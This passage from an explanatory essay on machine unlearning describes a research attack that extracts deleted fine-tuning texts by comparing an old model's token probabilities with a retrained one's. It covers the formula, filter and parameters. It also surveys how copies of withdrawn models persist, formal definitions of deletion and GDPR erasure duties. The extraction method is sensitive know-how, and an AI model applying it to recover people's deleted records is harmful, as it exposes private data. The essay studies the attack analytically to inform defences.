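apart from a constant that is the same for every token and does not affect the choice between them. If $w$ is 1, $q$ is simply the old model. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the two models, so it favours tokens that became less likely when the provider removed the deleted texts. Real training does not blend probabilities in exactly this way, so whether the formula is useful depends on the experiments.

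Suppose a deleted medical note says "The patient reports pain in the jaw", and only three tokens could follow "the". With $w=2$, the formula amounts to squaring each token's old probability and dividing by its new one.

| Next token | Old model | New model | Weight in $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| jaw | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| knee | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

An attacker who has only the old model and always takes its most probable token gets "back", a common complaint in medical notes. An attacker with both models gets "jaw", because the old model gives it four times the probability that the new one does. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. In this example, any $w$ above about 1.14 changes the choice. Correcting one token can also improve everything after it, since a model that has written "back" will probably go on to describe a back problem.

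The formula has a weakness with tokens that both models consider nearly impossible. A fourth token with a probability of 0.000004 in the old model and one in a trillion in the new one would get a weight of 16, ten times that of "jaw". Wu and colleagues therefore add a filter, which admits a token $v$ only if

$$p_{\text{old}}(v)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\max_{u}\,p_{\text{old}}(u).$$

They usually set $\gamma$ to 0.00001. The cutoff in the example is then 0.000005, which excludes the absurd token and keeps the other three. With $\gamma$ above 0.8, only "back" would remain. A filter that strict would defeat the purpose, because the attacker would just get the old model's own choice.

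Wu and colleagues argue that the attack also threatens closed services, because someone may have saved the old model's probabilities from an earlier attempt to extract the texts. But those saved probabilities cover only what followed "back". Once the attack writes "jaw" instead, the attacker needs the old model's probabilities for what follows "jaw", and only someone with the weights can still calculate them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not have saved enough outputs.

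### How much the new release adds

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on two language models from 2023, Phi-1.5 with 1.3 billion weights and Llama2-7B with 7 billion. They fine-tuned each model on a collection of texts, with three passes over the data for Phi-1.5 and two for Llama2-7B. To delete a tenth of the collection, they returned to the public pre-trained model and repeated the fine-tuning without those texts. This is exact unlearning with respect to the fine-tuning data.

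Three of the collections, MUSE, TOFU and WMDP, are standard in unlearning research. Wu and colleagues used BBC news articles from MUSE, questions and answers about invented authors from TOFU, and biology papers from WMDP. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 fictitious medical notes, of which they deleted 100. They counted a text as extracted if every word of its missing part appeared in the output in the right order.

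| Data and model | New copy only | Old copy only | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Medical notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The deletion itself worked, since the new copy alone completes hardly any of the texts, about as many as a model could guess without having seen them.

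For Llama2-7B, most of the leakage comes from the old copy alone. On the news articles, the old copy gives an extraction rate of 38.4%, and the new release adds 5.4 percentage points. On the other two collections, the old copy alone gives at least two thirds of the rate reached with both models. For Phi-1.5, however, the new release more than doubles the rate on the news articles and biology papers. These two results are the basis for the abstract's statement that the attack doubles extraction "in some cases".

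The old copy alone revealed 14 of the 100 deleted medical notes, and the two copies together revealed 21. One invented patient had asked her doctor about a drug that prevents HIV infection. Given her name, date of birth and date of visit, the old copy alone reproduced most of her note, so an attacker would have learned little more about her from the new copy.

The balance between the two harms seems to depend on how well the old model memorised the texts. When Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on the news articles for more passes, the old copy reproduced more by itself, and having both copies gave less of an advantage. The number of deleted texts made little difference, whereas in the attacks on weights and class probabilities described earlier, deleting records in batches gave each record some protection. Batches probably offer less protection here because the attacker already knows how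 a text begins, which distinguishes it from the others. Retraining with unrelated texts mixed in, one of two defences in the paper, also gave little protection.

A test on a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights, fits this pattern. The model completed 1.8% of the deleted TOFU texts before the deletion and 1.3% after it, while an attacker with both versions completed 5.5%. That is three times as many as an attacker with only the old model, though the gain is small, at 3.7 percentage points. A developer who checked only the old model would have found it barely better at these texts than a model that had never seen them, and might have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing.

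These models are old. The deleted texts came from fine-tuning sets, as in *TRACE*, so the results apply most directly to the many organisations that fine-tune an open-weight model on their own documents and then publish it.

Wu and colleagues set $w$ to 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B. These values worked well on the news articles, where the researchers could compare the output with the deleted texts. A real attacker could make that comparison only with deleted texts they already had. But the same values also produced gains on TOFU and WMDP, so the attack does not seem to need careful tuning for each dataset.

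A more serious problem is that the difference between the last two columns may overstate the effect of the new release. The "old copy only" attacker just generates text from the old model. A cleverer attacker could compare the old model with the pre-trained model that Wu and colleagues started from, which is public. The old model differs from the pre-trained one by its training on all the fine-tuning texts, including the deleted ones, so the same formula could be applied to that pair. Wu and colleagues adapted their method from an attack on image generators that compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but they leave the use of other public models to future work. If such a comparison works for language models, part of what looks like added leakage was already available to anyone with the old copy.

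### Who gains and who loses from the deletion

Having the new model as well as the old one helped an attacker less after approximate unlearning than after retraining. Wu and colleagues tried six approximate methods on TOFU with Phi-1.5. An attacker with both copies completed between 7.3% and 9.0% of the deleted texts, compared with 12.0% after retraining and 7.0% with the old copy alone. Five of the methods cut the new model's score on the retained texts to about half that of the retrained model, which made it a poor reference for the attack. The least damaging method produced the 9.0%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the attack used $w=1.2$ after approximate unlearning and 2.0 after retraining.

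The attack in *TRACE* compared the models' weights directly and worked much better after approximate unlearning than after retraining. The two results are compatible because a crude deletion can leave a clear trace in the weights while making the model's answers too erratic for an attacker to rely on. Someone who has downloaded both versions can use either attack, so they can choose the one that works better against the provider's unlearning method.

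*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* warns that unlearning may increase leakage. Whether it does so overall depends on how many attackers have the old copy. For the news articles and Llama2-7B, the deletion raises the extraction rate from 38.4% to 43.8% for those who have it. For those who do not, it lowers the rate from 38.4% to 1.3%. If $h$ is the share of attackers with the old copy, the average rate after the deletion is

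$$43.8\,h+1.3\,(1-h),$$

which is below 38.4 as long as $h$ is less than about 87%. For Phi-1.5, where the new release adds more, the limit is 44%. So a deletion can reduce the total leakage even if many people kept the old model, provided that latecomers cannot easily get hold of it.

If the unlearning was only approximate, people who download the model afterward may still be able to learn something about the deleted data. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, a 2025 study of language models, an auditor could still detect deleted texts with very high confidence. People who have the unlearned weights can also sometimes restore removed knowledge by training the model further.

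### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions

People who download a model often change it and publish the result. They may fine-tune it on their own data, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits so that it fits on a home computer. Others then download these versions and change them again, so some versions of a model can come from people who never had contact with the original developer.

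A deletion does not change the versions that users have already derived from the original model, because each is a separate file, calculated once from the weights available at the time. Suppose a weight is 0.84 in the original model and a later deletion changes it to 0.80. Before the deletion, one user had fine-tuned the model, which raised the weight to 0.89. A second had averaged the model with another whose weight was 0.60, which gave 0.72, and a third had rounded the weight to 0.8.

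| Version | Made from the old weight | Made again from the new weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.85, if training again has the same effect |
| Merged | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Compressed | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the developer publishes 0.80, the other users' files still contain 0.89, 0.72 and 0.8. Each maker would have to notice the new release and repeat their work from it. Repeating a merge is easy if the other model is still available, but repeating fine-tuning requires the training data and computing time again. A fine-tuner could instead subtract 0.04 from their finished weight. However, fine-tuning from a different starting point might have changed the weight by a different amount, so the result isn't guaranteed to match a model without the deleted record.

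In the last row, the deletion was too small to survive the rounding, so a compressed copy of the unlearned model has the same weight as a compressed copy of the original. This can happen in real models. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* recounts a 2024 finding by Zhang and others that storing unlearned models at four bits per weight brought back a substantial part of the removed knowledge. Even a user who replaces an old compressed file with one made from the new release may therefore undo some of the deletion.

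A descendant may leak less than its parent. In the merged version, the deletion would have moved the weight by only 0.02 instead of 0.04, so half of the trace is gone. Fine-tuning on unrelated texts can overwrite some of what a model memorised. Light compression probably preserves most of what the model memorised, since it is designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. Wu and colleagues extracted texts only from direct copies, so their rates do not apply to altered ones.

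### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Some developers have withdrawn an open-weight model instead of publishing a corrected one. This avoids added leakage from a new release, but users still have the copies they downloaded. One of the best-known cases is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) explains that Runway created it in 2022 with funding from Stability AI.

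The older version of Stable Diffusion was trained on data from LAION, a public index of images and captions. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the full index of more than five billion entries included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the model for download. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making it "disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet".

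LAION took its index offline immediately and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed. Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it. In the week of that release, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open-weight models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the removal came days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why the model was still there, but Runway described it as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

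Copies of the model remained even on Hugging Face. Removing the original broke software that fetched it from Runway's address, and in a discussion titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, one user told others to use a different copy. Two years later, in August 2026, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* still described its repository as a mirror of Runway's. An archive by ZXC172, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026 and pointed to another copy with the same hash as Runway's original file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

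Platforms can use hashes to find and block exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash. In September 2025, Hugging Face still listed Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a conversion for Apple devices, and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, which stores the weights with half the usual number of bits. Both are practically the same model as the original, but a search for the original's hash would find neither.

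Hashes also help people who want to preserve withdrawn models. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described how users had copied models deleted from Civitai, another repository, to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Users couldn't find these copies by searching Hugging Face for the person depicted, but a separate website let them enter the deleted model's name, old address or hash and sent them to the new location.

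The main worry about Stable Diffusion 1.5 is that people use it to produce new abuse images, which is a different harm from revealing a training record. But if someone depicted in a training image asked for its removal today, Runway still could not apply that request to any of the copies above.

### GEITje and its descendants

A Dutch case from January 2025 is closer to an ordinary deletion request, because the complaint was about particular works in the training data. According to *LLM Taken Down in Netherlands Due to Training on Copyrighted Materials* (Apostol, 2025), Edwin Rijgersberg built the language model in question, GEITje-7B, as a hobby project. He started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral AI, and continued its training on ten billion tokens of Dutch text.

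The Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN objected that these texts included tens of thousands of books copied from Library Genesis, an illegal online library. Rijgersberg replied that the law permits text and data mining for scientific purposes, and that scientists were using the model. BREIN answered that anyone could also download it for commercial use. Rijgersberg gave in. According to the notice on *GEITje-7B-chat*, one of the model's two chat versions, Rijgersberg deleted all weights and checkpoints from the repository. About a week later, BREIN persuaded the maker of a second Dutch model built on Mistral 7B to take it offline too.

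Rijgersberg did almost everything he could with the files he controlled. But below the notice, Hugging Face still listed eleven fine-tuned models and five compressed versions in the model's family tree. Deleting one model's weights had no effect on the others, because each belongs to whoever uploaded it.

Several copies remained after the withdrawal. In March 2025, Hugging Face still listed Sombressoul's *GEITje-7B-GGUF*, a set of four compressed files of the base model. The hosting company Featherless still had an entry for the base model itself, *GEITje-7B* (2023), in May 2026. In July 2026, tensorblock's *GEITje-7B-chat-v2-GGUF* offered the other chat version at twelve levels of compression, from 2.7 to 7.7 gigabytes. The largest file is described there as having "extremely low quality loss". Only six people or programs had downloaded anything from this repository in the preceding month,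 but a single copy is enough for an attacker.

One descendant of GEITje, Bram Vanroy's fine-tuned GEITje-7B-ultra, did go offline. The OSAI Index, a catalogue of open AI models, lists its weights as no longer available on Hugging Face. Somebody had to remove it separately from GEITje, and by then others had copies. On 21 February 2026, more than a year after GEITje's withdrawal, a user published *GEITje-7b-ultra-Heretic* (2026), a modified version of Vanroy's model. Anyone tracing the disputed books through these models would have to follow them from GEITje to Vanroy's version and then to the new one, whose maker had no part in the original dispute.

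A developer in Rijgersberg's position also has no complete list of the people to contact. A download counter records the number of downloads but not who made them, and it doesn't include copies passed on privately. This would make any legal duty to notify recipients harder to meet.

The surviving files do not prove that anyone can extract a particular book from them. BREIN's complaint that the model had been trained on the books did not depend on the model reproducing them. Rijgersberg never released an unlearned version, but the holder of a GEITje copy can still compare it with Mistral 7B, which is the same model before the additional Dutch training. The formula of Wu and colleagues could in principle be applied to the two models to bring out what that training added. Because the additional training covered ten billion tokens, the comparison would be much less precise than one between versions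 that differ by a few deleted texts.

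## What deletion can mean once others hold copies

Edwin Rijgersberg deleted every GEITje file he controlled, but other people's copies are still online. Whether the deletion succeeded depends on what deletion is supposed to achieve. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions, which conflict once someone other than the provider has kept the original model.

In one example, a provider trains a model on many people's records, including Alice's, and publishes it. Dan downloads it. Alice then asks for deletion. The provider erases her record, retrains from scratch on the remaining data, publishes the new model and destroys its own copy of the old weights. Dan downloads the new model too. In the simplest version, the "model" is the salary total used earlier, and Dan can subtract the new total, 361,000, from the old one, 412,000, to work out that Alice earned 51,000.

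### Equivalence to retraining

The provider met the usual standard for unlearning, equivalence to retraining, because it retrained the model without Alice's record and published the result. That standard doesn't cover Dan's old copy. Equivalence to retraining can also fail to protect a deleted record from someone who has only seen the new model.

Chourasia and Shah show this with a model that is the sum of the data. People see the published sum before they decide whether to ask for deletion. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a non-negative number does. An attacker knows that the data are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and wants to know whether the middle person's number is −1 or 1.

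| Data | First sum | Numbers deleted | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The middle person leaves in both cases, and the final sum is always what retraining would give. Yet an attacker can infer from a final sum of 2 that the deleted number was −1, and from a final sum of −2 that it was 1. The attacker doesn't need to see the first sum or the deletion requests, only to know how people would react.

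The middle person's number determined the sign of the first sum, and that sign determined which of the other two people left. The final sum shows which of them stayed. Retraining removes a record from the model, but it cannot undo the record's influence on whose records remain in the data.

People's deletion requests can depend on what a published model reveals, even if they follow no fixed rule. Chourasia and Shah imagine that a published model exposes one person's presence in the training data, and that many members of this person's group then ask for deletion. The next model contains less information about that group, which hints that the exposed person belongs to it.

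Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe how one deletion can prompt another. In their example, a new language model does not reproduce Alice's data, so she does not ask for deletion. The provider updates the model after each deletion request, and a few weeks later the model starts repeating her personal information, so she asks for deletion too. They cite some evidence that this can happen from Carlini and others, who found that removing the records most exposed to membership inference made other records more exposed.

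Their second example concerns open weights. A company lets the public try a model, collects deletion requests, processes them together and then publishes the weights. Bob saw no trace of his data during the trial, so he did not request deletion, but the published model reproduces his data when it is too late for him to ask. People may also coordinate, as when a guild of romance novelists votes to withdraw all its members' books. Cianfarani and Cohen study how such requests affect a model's accuracy, not privacy, but their examples make it hard to defend the assumption that people decide whether to request deletion without looking at the model. They note that definitions which rely on this assumption remain popular.

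### A guarantee for people who react

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, wrote the first guarantee for adaptive requests, meaning requests that depend on what the provider has already published. (Cianfarani and Cohen use the word more narrowly. They let a non-adaptive requester see the first model, so by their definition the people in the sum example are not adaptive.)

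Gupta and colleagues were mainly worried that adaptive requests break the algorithms. Some fast unlearning methods make random choices during training, and their guarantees cover only requests that don't depend on those choices. For example, a version of SISA might assign 21 people's records to two shards by flipping a coin for each, so that at least 11 people end up in the same shard. If the published model lets people work out who is in which shard, ten of them can leave so that the remaining 11 all come from one shard. Retraining from scratch would flip the coins again, and all 11 would land together only once in 1,024 times. The unlearned model is therefore easy to tell from a retrained one, although the method would have been exact if people's decisions to leave hadn't depended on the published model. Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA in practice, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST,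 with requests that responded to the published models.

Their guarantee applies to any way of choosing requests. Write $u_1,\dots,u_t$ for the requests so far, $D_t$ for the data that remain, $A$ for the training algorithm and $\theta_t$ for the models the provider has after unlearning. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the requests, every set $E$ of possible outcomes must satisfy

$$P\big(\theta_t\in E\mid u_1,\dots,u_t\big)\;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,P\big(A(D_t)\in E\big)+\beta.$$

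Here α and β correspond to ε and δ, and γ allows exceptions for a few unlucky sequences of requests. The limit applies only to outcomes that would make an observer suspect that the provider had not retrained. Gupta and colleagues see no harm in an observer becoming confident that it had.

An ordinary unlearning guarantee provably extends to adaptive requests, which users choose after seeing published outputs, if those outputs reveal little about the provider's random choices. Guarantees for methods that make no random choices, or make them only after the request arrives, already cover adaptive requests.

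The sum is deterministic and meets the adaptive guarantee with α, β and γ all zero, even if people leave one at a time, yet its final value still reveals information about the middle person. The flaw is on the right-hand side of the formula, where the baseline is retraining on $D_t$, the records of those who stayed, and that set of people already depends on the deleted record.

Chourasia and Shah's Theorem 3.1 turns this into a general result. Some algorithm meets the adaptive guarantee perfectly, yet an attacker who designs how users react can identify a record deleted at step $i$ from the next release alone, with probability at least

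$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{i-3}\qquad\text{for } i>3.$$

That is 50% at the fourth step and 99.2% at the tenth. Real users do not arrange their requests to expose a stranger, so we can infer little from the theorem about how much a typical service leaks. But it shows that a service can meet the guarantee and still leak this way.

Chourasia and Shah therefore stop using retraining as the standard. Under their definition, the new model must be nearly indistinguishable from some random result that depends neither on the deleted record nor on requests it influenced. A provider that always published the same untrained model would meet this definition but fail the retraining standard, even though a model that has learned nothing cannot reveal anything. They also rule out secret stored state because of the slow leaks described earlier.

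They prove that under this definition, a provider cannot protect deleted people from adaptive requests unless it also limits what it reveals about people who are still in the data. A record does the damage while it is there, by shaping what others see and therefore who leaves. Suppose each release reveals at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}$ about any current record, and the deletion guarantee is $\varepsilon_{\text{dd}}$ when nobody reacts. If the people making requests have seen $p$ earlier releases, the guarantee weakens to

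$$\varepsilon_{\text{dd}}+p\,\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}=0.05$, ten earlier releases add 0.5. (These quantities measure a variant of indistinguishability called Rényi divergence, but larger values again mean weaker protection.)

If nobody reacted to the old model, Alice's provider also meets this definition, because the result of retraining on the remaining records then does not depend on hers. Dan can still subtract one total from the other. Like the usual standard, the definition covers only what the provider publishes after the deletion.

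### Deletion as confidentiality

Garg and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, want a deletion to leave things as if Alice had never sent the company any data. Formally, they compare the real world with an ideal one in which she never contacts the company. Let $S$ be the company's memory at the end, and $V$ everything that other people have seen. For every test $T$ that answers yes or no,

$$\big|P\big(T(S_{\text{real}},V_{\text{real}})=\text{yes}\big)-P\big(T(S_{\text{ideal}},V_{\text{ideal}})=\text{yes}\big)\big|$$

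must be negligibly small.

Including $V$ makes this definition far stricter than the others. Dan is one of the other people, so both his downloads are in $V$. Their totals differ in the real world, but both would have been 361,000 in the ideal one. Checking whether the totals are equal is therefore enough to tell the two worlds apart, and the provider fails by the largest possible margin.

The provider had already broken the condition with its first release, before Alice asked for deletion, because Dan's download was 412,000 and would have been 361,000 without her data. A company does not know in advance who will ask for deletion, so to meet the condition it has to hide everyone's data from everyone else from the start. This also removes the problem in the sum example, because people can't react to information they never receive.

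Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, call this approach deletion as confidentiality and consider it too restrictive. It rules out a public bulletin board, for example, where Alice posts messages so that others will read them. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, add that a single leaked bit violates the condition, so it excludes social networks, messaging apps and any other service that passes on what its users write. Garg and colleagues accept the restriction because, in their view, a company that gives data to outsiders can no longer ensure that it is deleted everywhere the company sent it.

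Under this definition, the company is not at fault for links it could not have known about. Suppose it gives a user a secret pseudonym, and the user opens a second account under that name. If the user then deletes only the first account, the second still contains a trace of it, but the company has no way to tell. The definition therefore assumes that the user tells nobody else anything and asks the company to delete everything she sent.

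In one machine-learning example, people send records to a company, which trains a model once it has enough of them and uses exact unlearning to remove records on request. No outsider receives the model or its predictions. The company sets the training threshold at random because, if it always trained at 100 records and other people had supplied 99, Alice's record would decide whether a model existed at all. A random threshold makes it unlikely that any one record is decisive. A company could publish a model if it had added enough noise that no single record affected it much, but publishing an ordinary model would fail the deletion requirement.

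Garg and colleagues also offer a conditional version for companies that have to share data. For instance, a small storage firm might rent disk space from a larger one. When a customer deletes a file, the small firm erases its own index entry and forwards the request. The conditional version assumes that the recipients handle deletion properly, so if a trace of the file survives, a recipient is at fault. It compares what the company and the recipients still have in memory at the end and ignores what the recipients saw along the way.

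Alice's protection depends on Dan. If he runs a cloud service under contract with the provider, the provider can tell him to erase the old model and anything he made from it, and the deletion can then count as complete. If he is an anonymous downloader who collects old models, the assumption is false and the conditional version gives her no guarantee. Godin and Lamontagne find the assumption unsatisfactory for a more basic reason: in this framework, "everyone else" includes the adversary who is trying to learn about Alice, so the guarantee depends on that adversary's good behaviour.

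### Deletion as control

Cohen, Smith and colleagues propose a definition called deletion as control, which lets people share data before a deletion but still restricts the provider afterwards. Once the provider has processed Alice's request, its memory and future behaviour must not depend on her data, except through effects the data have already had on other people. If Bob copied one of Alice's posts on the bulletin board, the provider has to remove her post but can keep Bob's copy.

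The formal version works like a replay. Take every message that people other than Alice sent to the provider, word for word, and send the same messages to a fresh copy of the provider that never hears from Alice. Could this copy have ended up in the state the real provider is in now? The answer can depend on the provider's random choices. Call the real ones $R$. A procedure called a simulator selects choices $R'$ for the replay, and the provider complies if

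$$R'\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}R\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{replayed state}=\text{real state})\ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition ensures that the choices in the replay are about as likely as the real ones. In effect, the provider needs a plausible explanation of its current state that doesn't involve Alice.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how little this can require. A provider stores a single random digit, adds each number it receives and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Suppose it starts with 7 and Alice sends 5, so it now stores 2. When she asks for deletion, it complies perfectly by doing nothing. It would also be storing 2 if it had started with 2 and Alice had sent nothing. Starting with 2 was exactly as likely as starting with 7, so nobody can learn anything about what she sent from the stored digit. If the provider had also kept the original 7, it would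 fail to comply, because no replay without Alice starts with 7 and ends with 2.

Alice's provider also passes. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that a provider complies if its memory reflects only the data it currently holds and not how it came to hold them, even when people choose their requests adaptively. If the provider stores the remaining records as a sorted list, together with a model trained on them from scratch with fresh random choices, the replay produces the same list. It also produces each possible model with the same probability as before, so both ε and δ are zero.

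Dan can still subtract, because the definition places no condition on what other people have seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might learn all of Alice's data before the deletion and even publish it afterwards. Dan's case is slightly different, since he did not know Alice's salary before the deletion and could work it out only because the provider carried out her request.

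Godin and Lamontagne's definition is weaker still. They want to separate deletion from privacy, so they let the provider keep anything that can be worked out from what others have already seen. Formally, a simulator given only the other people's view must be able to produce the provider's state. The provider can therefore keep the old weights once Dan has them, and it can even keep Alice's salary on file once it has published both salary totals, since the totals reveal it. Godin and Lamontagne stress that a provider must still respect its users' privacy under whatever other rules apply. Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that a provider could avoid deleting anything by publishing everything it stores.

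The table applies each definition to Alice's case, to a variant in which the provider keeps the old weights, and to the sum example.

| Definition | Retrained, old weights erased | Retrained, old weights kept | Sum example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence to retraining | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Chourasia and Shah | Passes, if nobody reacted to the old model | Passes, if also no later model uses the old weights | Fails |
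| Deletion as confidentiality | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Deletion as control | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Godin and Lamontagne | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Deletion as control permits the sum example by design. The replay includes other people's deletion requests exactly as they sent them, so anyone who left because of the first sum also leaves in the replay. Chourasia and Shah regard this as a leak, but under this definition it counts as an effect that has already reached other people.

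### Whether a comparison attack is a failure of deletion

Only deletion as confidentiality treats Dan's subtraction as a failure, and it does so by forbidding the first release. Chourasia and Shah leave such attacks out for the reason mentioned earlier, which they give in a footnote. Written out in full, their argument has three premises:

1. The right to deletion concerns what the provider does after the request, and does not extend to what it has already published.
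2. A comparison attack needs something that the provider published before the request.
3. If an attack needs such material, the right to deletion does not cover it.

So the right does not cover comparison attacks. The argument depends on the third premise, which is missing from the footnote.

The first premise is reasonable, at least as an account of what a provider can control. The provider cannot make Dan forget the old total. The second premise is true of any comparison between an old release and a new one.

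One objection to the third premise is that Dan needed the new total as well as the old one, and the provider published the new total after Alice's request and because of it. Suppose a company publishes Alice's salary plus a secret random number on Monday, then publishes the random number on Tuesday. The random number has nothing to do with Alice, but publishing it discloses her salary. Similarly, the old total is Alice's salary plus 361,000, the sum of everyone else's salaries, and the provider then publishes the 361,000. The provider could not recall the old total, but it could still decide what to publish next.

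A defender of the footnote can answer that the provider had no acceptable alternative. Alice asked it to stop using her record, so the old total had to go, and any accurate total for the people who stayed would have exposed her. If the right to deletion forbade the new release, the provider could not publish correct figures about people who never objected. The company with the random number, by contrast, could have said nothing on Tuesday without harming anyone.

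That is a good reply for a provider that must publish exact figures at once. Most providers can instead wait until several people have asked for deletion and remove their data together, publish a less precise result, or publish nothing for a while. Each option has drawbacks, but the provider can still meet its duty to delete. The provider also knows that the old version is in circulation, because it released that version.

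The defender could add that Alice accepted the risk by asking for deletion. This assumes that she knew about the risk, and it does not cover people who never asked for deletion. In the earlier median example, a requester's deletion revealed another participant's value. The footnote's argument does not apply to that participant, who made no request and whose complaint is that the provider disclosed their data.

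Chourasia and Shah's sum example also casts doubt on the third premise. The leak depends on a sum that the provider published before anyone asked for deletion, since without it nobody would have had anything to react to. They still count the leak as a failure because their attacker sees only the final sum. Their criterion is therefore what the attacker has seen, not whether an earlier release contributed to the leak. This is a reasonable threat model for attackers who arrive late, but it does not show that the right to deletion offers nothing against attackers who came early. Their remedy would also help against Dan. If the old model was noisy enough to reveal little about Alice, and the provider computes the new one only from that published model and the remaining records, the limit on what the old model reveals about her also holds for the two models together.

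The earlier distinction between continuing and added leakage settles part of the dispute. The first premise covers continuing leakage, which the provider cannot change later. But the footnote contains no good reason to ignore added leakage. In the salary example, the old total did not reveal what Alice earned until it was combined with the new release.

A definition that drew the line here would limit how much more Dan can infer about Alice from both releases than from the first alone. None of the definitions above does this. A provider that ignored Alice's request and left the old model online would fully satisfy such a limit, so it would have to be combined with a rule that the provider stops using her record, such as deletion as control. For exact salary totals, the two conflict as soon as one person leaves, because the rule requires a total without Alice and the limit forbids publishing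 it. To meet both, the provider has to publish later or less precisely.

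## What the law asks of those who hold a copy

In the European Union, a company that receives Alice's deletion request has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and cannot choose whichever definition of deletion suits it. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not mention machine learning. Most of its duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data.

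### Erasing and notifying under the GDPR

Under Article 17(1) of the GDPR, people can demand that a controller erase their personal data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. For training data, the likely grounds are that the person has withdrawn consent, that they have objected and the controller has no overriding reason to continue, or that the controller never had a lawful basis. A developer with a lawful basis other than consent can therefore sometimes refuse.

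Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing it, so if a model's weights contain Alice's data, the duty to erase it covers every copy the provider controls, including checkpoints and backups. A provider that retrains perfectly but archives the old weights would then meet the usual computer-science standard for unlearning and still fall short of Article 17. The exceptions in Article 17(3) include freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and research that erasure would seriously impair, but not keeping an old version in case of a rollback.

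A cloud company that only runs the model on the provider's instructions is a processor, and the provider can tell it to erase its copy. Independent downloaders are harder to deal with. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made personal data public and then has to erase them must take "reasonable steps" to inform other controllers processing the data that the person wants them to erase any links, copies or replications. The provider meets this duty by taking those steps, even if a downloader such as Dan's company receives the message and does nothing.

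The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* explains that what is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The provider of a published model can, at almost no cost, put a notice on the download page and write to the accounts that have published modified versions. GEITje's page listed 16 such versions, and Rijgersberg could have contacted their makers in an afternoon. He could not have traced anonymous downloaders, however much he spent. Article 17(2) does not mention models, and neither does its explanatory recital, whose British version is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 66 UK GDPR*. It is therefore uncertain how much a regulator would demand between these extremes.

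The EU's Court of Justice has applied the duty to a chain of holders, though in a much simpler case. In *Proximus* (2022), a telephone subscriber wanted their details removed from public directories. The court held that the regulator could require the directory publisher to inform the operator that had supplied the data and the other publishers that had received them. The regulator could also require the publisher to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. The companies involved were few and known, and each could find the entry and remove it. Someone who has fine-tuned an old model would have to repeat the fine-tuning from the new weights.

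Article 19 is broader in one respect, because the controller must report an erasure to "each recipient" of the data, and a recipient can be a private person as well as a company. The controller must also tell Alice who the recipients are if she asks. A provider that has licensed its model to 12 hospitals has to notify all 12. The duty to notify ends where notification is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A large number of recipients does not by itself make the effort disproportionate. If 12,000 people registered an email address to download the model, one automated message could reach most of them. If they downloaded it without registering, the provider has no contact details for them.

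Notification can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. If a message names Alice and describes her record, every holder of the old weights learns what to look for, and the attacks on language models described earlier depend on knowing how a deleted text begins. A safer message would ask recipients to replace version 1 with version 2 without giving the reason. But recipients who still have the training data need to know which record to erase, so the provider may have to send different messages to different recipients.

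### Whether a model contains personal data

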